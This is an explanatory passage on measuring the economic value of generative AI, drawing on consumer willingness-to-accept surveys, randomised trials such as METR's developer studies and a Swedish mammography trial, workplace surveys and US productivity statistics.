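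### Has AI become more valuable to each user?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the average valuation rose 27%, from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Over the same period, the number of users grew from 99 million to 115 million, and the total valuation rose from $116 billion to $172 billion.

Part of the rise in the average may come from a change in the offers. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a slide presentation by Collis, one of the researchers, describes a survey of 2,000 users in which the highest offer was $400. It dates the survey to the end of 2024 but gives the same $98 average. It also lists the share of people who refused each offer. Joining those shares with straight lines gives an average of $98 and a median between $3 and $4, close to the $3.40 that the paper reports for July 2025. The presentation and the paper therefore probably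 describe the same data, despite their different dates and sample sizes. If so, the $98 should be compared with the $400 row of the table, which makes the rise in the average about 9%.

Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier used the same $98 to estimate a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). That estimate assumed 82 million users. The $116 billion total is higher entirely because it assumes more users.

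The rise in the median is better evidence that people value AI more, since the cap has little effect on it. A small survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of $0.52. By March 2026 the median was more than twenty times as high, though still modest.

Value per user has since stopped growing, at least for a while. The total reached $183 billion in July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, but the average valuation was slightly lower than in March, so the increase came entirely from a larger number of users.

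### What people are answering

The offer was hypothetical, and people may choose differently when real money is at stake, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. Respondents who refuse $500 in a survey don't give up any real money, so they can use the answer to express enthusiasm for AI or irritation with the question. Those who accept $10 don't have to give up the chatbot. The bias could therefore raise or lower the valuations. For Facebook, Collis reports that valuations with real consequences were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. This doesn't justify multiplying the AI figure by 3.5, but it suggests that hypothetical surveys don't always exaggerate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the bias probably affects every wave of their survey, so changes over time are more informative than levels, but this holds only if the offers also stay the same.

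A real offer to pay people to give up AI would be hard to enforce. Researchers can check whether someone has deactivated a Facebook account, but AI now appears in search results and office software, so a participant who promised to give up all of it could hardly avoid it.

The other way to value a product is to ask how much people would pay to have it, known as willingness to pay (WTP). Sunstein (2018), in *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?*, found a median WTP of $1 a month and a median WTA of $59. Some respondents may have named a tiny sum in protest at being asked to pay for something that had always been free. In many other experiments, WTA is about twice WTP, according to the World Happiness Report (2026), because people value a thing more once they own it. Dividing a person's WTA by two would still not reliably give that person's WTP. Chapman, Dean and colleagues, in *Willingness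 to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, found that the two measures were at best weakly correlated when people valued lotteries.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose willingness to accept (WTA) because their respondents already have the tools, and it is the right measure of what Americans would lose if AI disappeared tomorrow. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the natural measure of what a new tool would add for people who have never used it, and would probably give a much lower figure. WTP also depends on income, since nobody can pay more than they have.

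The survey's baseline is a month without any AI tools, in which users would fall back on search engines and colleagues. This works for estimating the value of AI as a whole, but it reveals little about the value of any single product, because respondents used 2.6 AI products on average and could switch between them. Consistent with this, people who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, and valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A developer therefore cannot claim its share of the $172 billion as the benefit of its own chatbot. It is also unclear how respondents understood the question, because the printed questionnaire says "any AI tool" where the paper's main text says "all AI tools". Someone who took "any" to mean a single tool would have named a lower price.

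People can put off some tasks for a few weeks, so the payment they would accept to give up AI for a month is less than one-twelfth of what they would accept for a year. The researchers give this as one reason their total may be too low. Over several years, the effect might reverse as people relearned old skills or found other help.

Even with these refinements, WTA would not measure what is good for people. In Marginal Revolution's *Valuing free goods*, the economist Tyler Cowen noted that a similar valuation of Facebook showed fairly strong demand but did not settle whether Facebook is good for its users on net. A person who cannot stop talking to a chatbot would demand a lot of money to give it up, and the survey would record a large benefit.

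### Work, subsidies and other missing entries

Almost half of respondents (48.6%) use AI for their jobs, and they value it more than others do. They probably account for more than half of the $172 billion, though some of that value comes from using AI at home. Adding the full $172 billion to an estimate of productivity gains would count part of the value twice.

The amount of overlap between survey answers and productivity figures depends on who benefits from the extra output. Suppose a freelance designer earns $300 more a month because AI lets her take on more clients. She would refuse $200 a month to give it up because she would lose that $300, which the productivity figures also count. An employee on a fixed salary whose boss gets all the extra output might ask for very little, so there would be hardly any overlap. If a third worker uses AI to finish early and spends the rest of the afternoon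 reading, that benefit appears in the survey but not in the output statistics, although a study of self-reported time savings might count it again. The published data do not separate these cases. Adding a question about giving up AI only outside work would remove most of the overlap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate is "not a full welfare analysis", because it leaves out producer surplus (what producers gain) and externalities, including changes in people's expertise and in the pace of scientific discovery. They note that consumers around the world paid an estimated $14.2 billion for generative AI in 2025, less than a tenth of the surplus they calculate for the United States alone. Collis compared $97 billion of surplus with $7 billion of revenue for 2024 and concluded that about 93% of the welfare gains went to consumers. But his calculation uses revenue rather than profit.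 If the companies made a loss, consumers received more than 100% of the net gain.

Lower prices raise the measured surplus even when the technology stays the same, because they transfer money from makers to users. If investors are covering the cost of free services when a survey is taken, the surplus it measures for users includes the investors' money.

A subsidy can also attract people whose use costs more to provide than it is worth to them. If, for illustration, serving each user cost $12 a month and everyone got the service free, more than half of users would value AI at less than the cost of providing it. (The real proportion could well be smaller, because people who place little value on AI often use it little and cost less to serve.) The total cost would be about $17 billion a year, or about a tenth of the $172 billion surplus. On these numbers, subsidies seriously weaken a claim about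 the typical user but have little effect on the total, provided that the high valuations at the top of the curve are genuine.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

Respondents say how much money they would accept to give up AI while everyone else keeps using it. For most products, other people's use makes no difference, since a household that gives up its dishwasher is not affected by the neighbours' dishwashers. But when other people's use makes life worse for those who abstain, the amount they would accept to quit alone includes compensation for being left out.

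*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much money American college students would accept to give up social media. The study used real money and a procedure that rewards honest answers. A student names the lowest payment she would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the price is at least as high as her figure, she is paid that price and must deactivate her account. If it is lower, she keeps her account. Exaggerating cannot raise the payment, and it could make her miss an offer she would have been glad to take.

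The students first named a price for quitting alone. They then named a price for quitting if the other participating students at their university were also paid to quit. Finally, they said whether they would want money, or would give up money, to have all the participants quit together, including themselves.

| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | Want $59 | Want $47 |
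| To quit when other participants are paid to quit too | Want $40 | Want $36 |
| To have everyone quit together | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |
| Share who are worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

Averaged over the two platforms, users wanted about $53 to quit alone but would have paid about $19 for everyone to quit. (Acemoglu's estimate of the harm from manipulative AI, described earlier, uses the ratio of these two sums.) The two answers are consistent, because compared with a world without the platform, the average user is $19 worse off if she uses it along with everyone else and $72 worse off if she alone quits. Staying is therefore worth $53 to her, although she would be happier if the platform did not exist, a situation Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap. A standard survey would record her as gaining $53 from the platform.

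Students most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. To check that the result didn't just reflect dislike of technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. The value of those apps stayed large and positive even when everyone would have to quit.

The samples were small, with 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users, and only about half of the users the researchers approached agreed to take part. The students least willing to leave may have been the most likely to decline, so the true average payment needed to get users to quit alone could be higher. Even among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

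### Is AI a trap of this kind?

Cowen finds the comparison far-fetched. In a post on Acemoglu's paper, he asks whether he has to use Midjourney, an image generator, because all his friends do, even though he wishes it didn't exist. He answers that he and many others simply find such tools fun. That seems right for making pictures and songs, and for much of what respondents told Brynjolfsson and colleagues they do with AI. The most common use by far was looking for information, and a person who asks a chatbot how to remove a wine stain, for example, does not put anyone else at a disadvantage.

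School is different, because grades and university places depend partly on how a student compares with others. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked American parents how much they would pay to give their teenager a three-month premium AI subscription worth $60. Real money was again at stake. Parents offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than when only 20% did.

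The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to reasoning skills, yet they were willing to pay almost exactly as much as the others. They were, however, more likely to say they would prefer that no student used AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

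Further experiments make it unlikely that parents offered more simply because they took wide use as a sign that the tools were good. When Bursztyn and colleagues told parents that more teenagers were using AI, parents did not rate its quality significantly higher or become less favourable to a ban. When parents who would rather see AI banned were asked why they let their own child use it, about a fifth mentioned children falling behind, the most common reason.

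This is good evidence that competition drives part of the demand for AI in schools, but weaker evidence of a full trap. Only a minority of parents favoured a ban until they heard about the risk, and the question about a ban didn't involve money. Parents also didn't say what they would pay, or want to be paid, for every student to lose access, the figure that turned negative for TikTok. And they were judging a product their children would use, so the teenagers might have answered differently.

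Other work suggests that these surveys could err in either direction. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann and Akçay (2026) model a trap that doesn't depend on status. Each person gains by using AI, but future AI systems learn from what these people produce and become less accurate and less varied until everyone is worse off. The model shows how this decline could happen but doesn't measure whether it is happening. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) find that embarrassment leads people to understate how much they want an AI companion. After a correction for this, the surplus from a free romantic companion becomes positive, so a survey may record too little benefit for that use.

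None of these studies asks adult chatbot users the question that exposed the social media trap, so the correction to the $172 billion is unknown. The estimated benefit to users would fall by about $14 billion a year for every $10 a month of the average valuation that reflects the disadvantage of being the only one without AI. That disadvantage may account for a large part of the valuation among people who rely on AI to keep up with colleagues and none of it among people who use AI for recipes.

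A net account of AI should also include its effects on people who don't use it. In the social media experiment, students without a TikTok account would have paid an average of $67 for the users to quit, more than twice what the users themselves would have paid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues screened out anyone who had never used generative AI, so their total counts the effects on such people as zero. Those people could include a student whose classmates all have a chatbot or a translator whose customers have switched to one.

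## Randomised trials and the choice of comparison group

A randomised trial measures what happens when some people go without AI, whereas valuation surveys ask people to imagine a month without it. Researchers randomly assign people, or single tasks, to "AI" or "no AI", so that apart from access to AI, the groups differ only by chance. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, AI caused the difference.

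Randomisation shows what caused the difference in outcomes within a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, advises readers to treat any single study as evidence about one combination of users, tasks and software, not about AI in general.

A trial can also miss effects that appear after it ends. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence by aleximas, describes an experiment in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain, but scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. If the researchers had stopped when the task was done, they would have found almost no effect.

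Other effects appear only when a whole market changes. A trial that gave chatbots to a few hundred novelists might show that the novelists write more books, but not what happens to readers and rival authors when everyone uses chatbots. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel used market data to study this. According to aleximas, they found that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell, mostly because of new authors. They still estimate that readers' surplus could eventually rise by 25–50%, because there is more to choose from.

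### Developers who thought they were faster

Many early trials used short, artificial exercises. The most repeated result, that programmers work 55% faster with GitHub Copilot, came from 95 developers doing a single two-hour exercise, as *Vibe Coding* (2026) recounts. (This is the trial that Acemoglu considered too narrow for his forecast.)

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the effect of AI on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. When allowed to use AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude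 models from that period.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Several factors could explain the slowdown. The developers already knew their code well, and the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not carry over to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

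METR's estimate is also imprecise. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the true slowdown could have been trivial. The proposed standards would accept a new causal claim only if chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than 0.5% of the time. METR's interval comes too close to zero to meet that test.

Effort matters to developers as well as time. Some participants said that AI made the work less effortful, and a person might reasonably prefer 71 minutes of easy work to an hour of hard work. The developer would then benefit at the expense of whoever pays for the hours.

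### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls these results unreliable, mainly because the developers no longer wanted to be in the control group.

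Some developers chose not to take part in the study. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine and a half with it, plus two that each take twenty hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

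METR's own data loosely fit this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports an overall speedup of 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound.

But a third is probably too high an estimate of the benefit in the example. Without AI, the developer might never have spent twenty hours on either long task. If each was worth only six hours of effort, doing it in two saves four hours, not eighteen. Developers told METR that they attempted different kinds of work once they had AI agents, so hours saved are a poor guide to value even when researchers measure them correctly.

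METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. The extra wage needed to persuade a developer to work without AI could itself be informative, because it measures willingness to accept with real money at stake.

### A baseline that nobody can observe

A trial can also lose its control group when people who agree to work without AI end up using it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns that participants may use AI after hours or encounter it in an ordinary search engine. METR's first trial allowed search engines in its no-AI condition. Suppose that AI cuts the time for a 100-minute task to 80 minutes, and that the control group uses it for 40% of their tasks. Their average falls to 92 minutes, so the trial would show a saving of 13% instead of 20%.

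Even if everyone in the control group avoids AI as instructed, they may no longer be the right comparison. Someone who has relied on AI for two years may be slower without it than if AI had never existed, and the quiz results from Shen and Tamkin make this more plausible. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A trial run today would measure the effect of taking AI away. A net account of AI to date should instead compare the present with a world in which people kept their old skills, which no trial can now recreate.

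Researchers have tried several substitutes for randomised trials. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and estimate how long each task would have taken without Claude Code. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and the true productivity gain as substantially lower. The method doesn't show whether the staff would have done the tasks at all without Claude Code.

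Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compares current output with past output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa infers that AI at least doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Comparisons with the past also have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed, a problem that randomisation is meant to solve.

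Researchers can also compare one AI model with another. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) does this, and its title gives the result. A company needs this comparison when deciding whether to pay for an upgrade, but it does not measure the value of having AI at all.

AI working alone is also becoming a serious comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, asked amateurs and professional creatives to design computer games with an AI coding agent, then sold the games to other participants. Across three studies with 1,025 people, games designed by an AI alone did better than those people designed with AI. A trial that compared only people with AI and people without it would not have included the best-performing arrangement.

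### Trials in ordinary workplaces

Randomised trials were easier to run when AI tools were scarce. During the early release of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the company's office software, each customer firm could buy only 300 licences. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, most of them Microsoft researchers, used this limit to run a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025).

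Workers assigned a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, compared with a usual 11.7. The paper's more prominent figure is a saving of 3.6 hours, for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues calculate it by attributing the whole effect of the licences to these regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. For an employer who wants to know the average effect of a licence, including unused ones, 1.3 hours is the relevant figure.

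Time in meetings did not change. That may be because people can't reorganise meetings on their own, and on a typical participant's team only about 12% of colleagues had Copilot. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a whole company adopts Copilot. Some workers in the control group obtained licences anyway, and any of them could have used ChatGPT. Spending less time on email is a benefit only if people do something more valuable with the time saved, and the researchers could not observe whether they did.

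*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has better measures of results. In early 2024, the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each complaint. Over four weeks, agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster than those without it, and their chats were 1.1% shorter. This cut about three seconds from the diagnosis and five seconds from the total length of an average chat. Agents handle two or three chats at once, so the saving in paid time is even smaller.

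Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, however, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent the day after the trial ended, so nobody can compare the two groups over a longer period.

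Quantity also rose while quality fell in software. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three trials covering nearly 5,000 developers, and aleximas reports that those using an AI tool submitted 26% more batches of code for review. The success rate of builds, which turn code into a working program, fell by 5.5 percentage points.

In job interviews, a benefit to participants in a trial may not be a benefit to everyone. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made the final decision. The main comparison covers 53,660 people, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 18% more likely to start work and stay at least a month. Those hired after an AI interview were no less productive.

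But suppose the employer had a fixed 212 jobs to fill, and equal groups of applicants got 112 of them after AI interviews and 100 after human ones. If AI interviewed everyone, there would still be 212 jobs, so the 12% advantage would disappear for applicants as a group. Only the employer's gain from choosing better would remain. If the employer instead hires everyone who seems good enough, more of the gain to applicants could survive. The burdens on the employer also matter. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews and that technical faults disrupted roughly 7% of them.

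The largest effects come from a trial of whole firms. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the control group, the startups given this information found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour did not change.

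The experiment randomised information rather than access, so it measures the value of knowing where to apply AI. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, which makes the average sensitive to a few successes. Revenue is also not profit, and some of the added revenue may have come from competitors' customers, in which case that part of the gain is largely a transfer.

### A trial that comes close to a net verdict

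Breast-cancer screening has a measurable benefit, finding cancers early, and a measurable harm, alarming women who have no cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

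| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance. The readings in the table show a 44% cut in reading workload, the same as in the interim results.

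Cancers found between screenings matter most because they tend to be aggressive. They were 12% less common with AI, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports as a reduction caused by AI. The data are too uncertain to support that claim, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show only that AI does not increase these cancers by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

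In the table, AI support led to 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number found afterwards would have fallen much further. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest must be cancers that would have surfaced more than two years later or never. Finding a cancer that would never have surfaced is overdiagnosis, and treating it harms the patient.

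*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The next round of screening will provide a better test, because if AI caught cancers early, there should be fewer left to find.

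Even with this doubt, a net verdict is much easier to reach here than in the workplace trials. The same group of women could gain or lose, and the researchers can count both effects per thousand women screened. The comparison is with the care the women would otherwise have received. Since no measured outcome clearly got worse, nobody has to weigh one against another. If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers but caused 760 extra false alarms, someone would have had to decide whether one earlier diagnosis is worth ten needless recalls. That judgement would be hard, but it would be the only one needed, and doctors could ask patients about it.

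The trial's conclusion still applies only to what the researchers measured. They did not report deaths, and the cost-effectiveness analysis is still to come. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. Here too, the baseline of screening without AI is disappearing, since Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method.

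### Why the verdicts do not add up

Trials of AI in mammography are hard to combine because they test different ways of using it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools three and gets a 13% increase in cancers detected, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more, but advises against using the figure. The Swedish trial compared AI-guided reading with reading by two radiologists and found 29% more cancers. Another trial replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found 4% more. A Korean study gave AI to radiologists working alone and found 13.8% more. A hospital choosing among these arrangements needs the result for the one it would use, which the average does not provide.

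The results are hard to add up across all uses of AI because they are measured in different units, including cancers, hours of email, seconds of chat and job offers. Converting everything to dollars would solve that problem, but the baselines would still differ. Gommers and colleagues compare against two trained radiologists, METR against a programmer with a search engine, and *Mapping AI into Production* against firms that were already free to use AI. Adding up the results could also count some gains twice.

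The uses tested in trials are also not a fair sample of all uses. Companies tend to test AI where they expect it to work, and the 66 firms in Microsoft's trial had all wanted to adopt Copilot early. Researchers can study some harms in trials, such as by testing AI-written persuasion on volunteers, but they can't randomly assign people to be defrauded. A total built from trials would therefore consist mostly of uses that someone had reason to hope would help.

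## Workplace surveys and national statistics

Surveys of whole workforces are less selective than trials, because they also reach people whose employers never tested an AI tool. But they record what people believe about their own work, and the developers in METR's study were badly wrong about theirs. Official productivity statistics don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they mix the effect of AI with everything else in the economy. Since ChatGPT's release, workers have reported large savings, while the statistics have shown little that is clearly due to AI.

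### Large savings for a few workers

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 American adults online. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of the 20,275 who had jobs. Of these workers, 33% use AI for work at least once a month and say it saves them an hour or more a week. The 9% who say they save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. Most workers (55%) do not use AI regularly.

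These shares imply a minimum for the average time saved across all workers. If the 9% save exactly eight hours a week each and the other 24% save exactly one, the average is 0.96 hours, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The average of the actual answers must be higher, since many people will have reported more than the minimum for their group.

The reported figures may be too high. Lazer and colleagues did not use a random sample. They weighted their sample to match the population by age, education and similar traits, but people who fill in online surveys may still use AI more than others of the same age and education. A worker who says AI saves her a day a week also has no record of how long her work would have taken without it. Errors among the heaviest users affect the result most. If the 9% counted as saving eight hours really save four, the minimum falls from 0.96 hours to 0.60.

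The savings go mostly to people who are already well off. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% report saving at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high school graduates. When Lazer and colleagues value each hour by household income, a tenth of workers receive 68% of the total value. Income weights like those described earlier would undo much of that concentration.

### Small effects on firms' sales

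For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had changed each firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives reported no effect, and the average gain was 0.29%. If all the time saved in the Northeastern survey had turned into extra sales, the gain would have been at least 2.5%, more than eight times as much.

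Part of this gap comes from how the executives answered. They chose from five ranges, and the researchers counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% might well have chosen "no impact". But even if every firm that chose "no impact" had gained 0.5%, the average would rise only to about 0.7%. Timing explains some of the rest, since the Northeastern survey came half a year later and use was growing fast.

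Executives may also be poor judges of how AI has affected their firms. Yotzov and colleagues show that their respondents' forecasts of sales and employment match later outcomes well, which is good evidence that the respondents know their firms. It doesn't show that they can separate the effect of AI from other influences on sales.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found a similar gap within a single survey of 734 American finance executives. The executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by an average of 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones. But their estimates of AI's effect on revenue and on the number of employees imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind improvements in the work. Some of the improvement may also never become anything a customer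 pays for.

### What becomes of a saved hour

Suppose an employee writes a weekly report in one hour with AI instead of two without it. She would tell a survey that AI saves her an hour, whatever happened next.

| What becomes of the hour | Measured output per hour | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague spends it correcting the report | No change | None |
| She goes home early on full pay | No change | What the free hour is worth to her |
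| She does extra work that customers want | Rises | The value of the extra output, minus materials |
| Her employer pays her for one hour less and cuts its prices | Rises | The value of whatever she does with the hour |
| She polishes a bid for a contract that some firm will win anyway | No change | Little or none |

People can subtract the time they spend checking AI's work from the time it saves them, but they may not know how long colleagues spend on the mistakes they missed. If AI saves someone an hour and a colleague spends 20 minutes fixing a missed mistake, the true saving is 40 minutes.

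Leisure is a real benefit that productivity statistics miss. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), relies mainly on a survey of the hours employers pay for, so an employee who leaves early without losing pay still counts as working. The leisure benefit may shrink as AI spreads. Lazer and colleagues found that in workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer has expected more of them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Demanding employers may also be more eager to use AI, so wide use may not have caused the higher expectations.

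The price cut in the fourth row is a transfer, because customers gain what the employee loses in pay. Society gains only the free hour, and the value of that hour depends on whether she finds something useful or pleasant to do with it. Price cuts can also distort the statistics. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a law firm cuts its fee for a contract from $1,000 to $800 and the price index misses the cut, the same contract counts as 20% less output.

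Bids, job applications and much advertising are contests for a fixed prize. A firm that uses AI to win more contracts will report a gain, while the firms that lost those contracts may not realise that a rival's AI was the reason. Averaging firms' reports can therefore overstate the benefit. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were associated with two motives for investing in AI: improving products, and reaching or serving customers better. Some of the gains linked to the second may have come at competitors' expense.

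### Did AI speed up American productivity?

Labour productivity in the United States has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to BLS, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. At the new rate, output per hour doubles in about 30 years instead of about 47.

Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's contribution was finally visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. The government had just revised its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 down to 181,000. Output had kept growing, so fewer people than previously thought must have produced it. Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

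In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. Working mostly with data up to June 2026, they find that the pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They still think large effects are likely later.

The official figures published since February favour the Federal Reserve economists' view. BLS now puts growth in 2025 at 2.3%, down from 3.2% in 2024. Part of the difference from Brynjolfsson's 2.7% may come from how growth is defined. BLS's first release for 2025 gave 2.2% when comparing whole years but 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Total factor productivity rose by 0.8% in 2025, and BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows its growth slowing in each of the last two years.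 Businesses used more AI in 2025 than in 2024, so if AI were the main cause of the pickup, growth should have risen.

The starting date also fits poorly with Brynjolfsson's reading. In an essay for the Washington think tank EIG (2026), the economist Chad Syverson notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. It coincided with a wave of job changes and new businesses during the pandemic. Syverson adds that AI may be contributing by now, and that the longer the acceleration lasts, the more plausible AI becomes as an important cause.

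National totals can't show whether the effect so far is small or zero. The executives' 0.29% over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year, while the latest annual revision changed the growth figures for both 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points. Quarterly figures are revised even more. BLS first put annualized growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6%, then raised it to 4.9% a month later.

The totals are more useful for testing large claims. If workers had turned the minimum saving from the Northeastern survey into output, it would have added about 0.7 points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release. Growth averaged 2.5% from 2023 to 2025, one point above the earlier rate, so AI would explain most of the increase. Either the older causes faded just as AI arrived, or much of the saved time never became output. The second explanation seems more likely, given how little the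 executives noticed.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If AI is causing the pickup, productivity should accelerate most in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity appears to have grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information and finance, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time. Exposed industries may have been growing faster anyway, so a widening gap between the groups would be better evidence of AI's effect.

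The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports, however, that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. Ma quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who thinks AI contributed a lot because output in information and communication technology rose even as employment fell.

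But the information sector includes software companies, and Carollo and colleagues note that AI model developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's growth may therefore come from selling AI, which is weak evidence that buyers benefit from it. Faster growth in industries that mainly buy AI, such as accounting or insurance, would be stronger evidence of that benefit.

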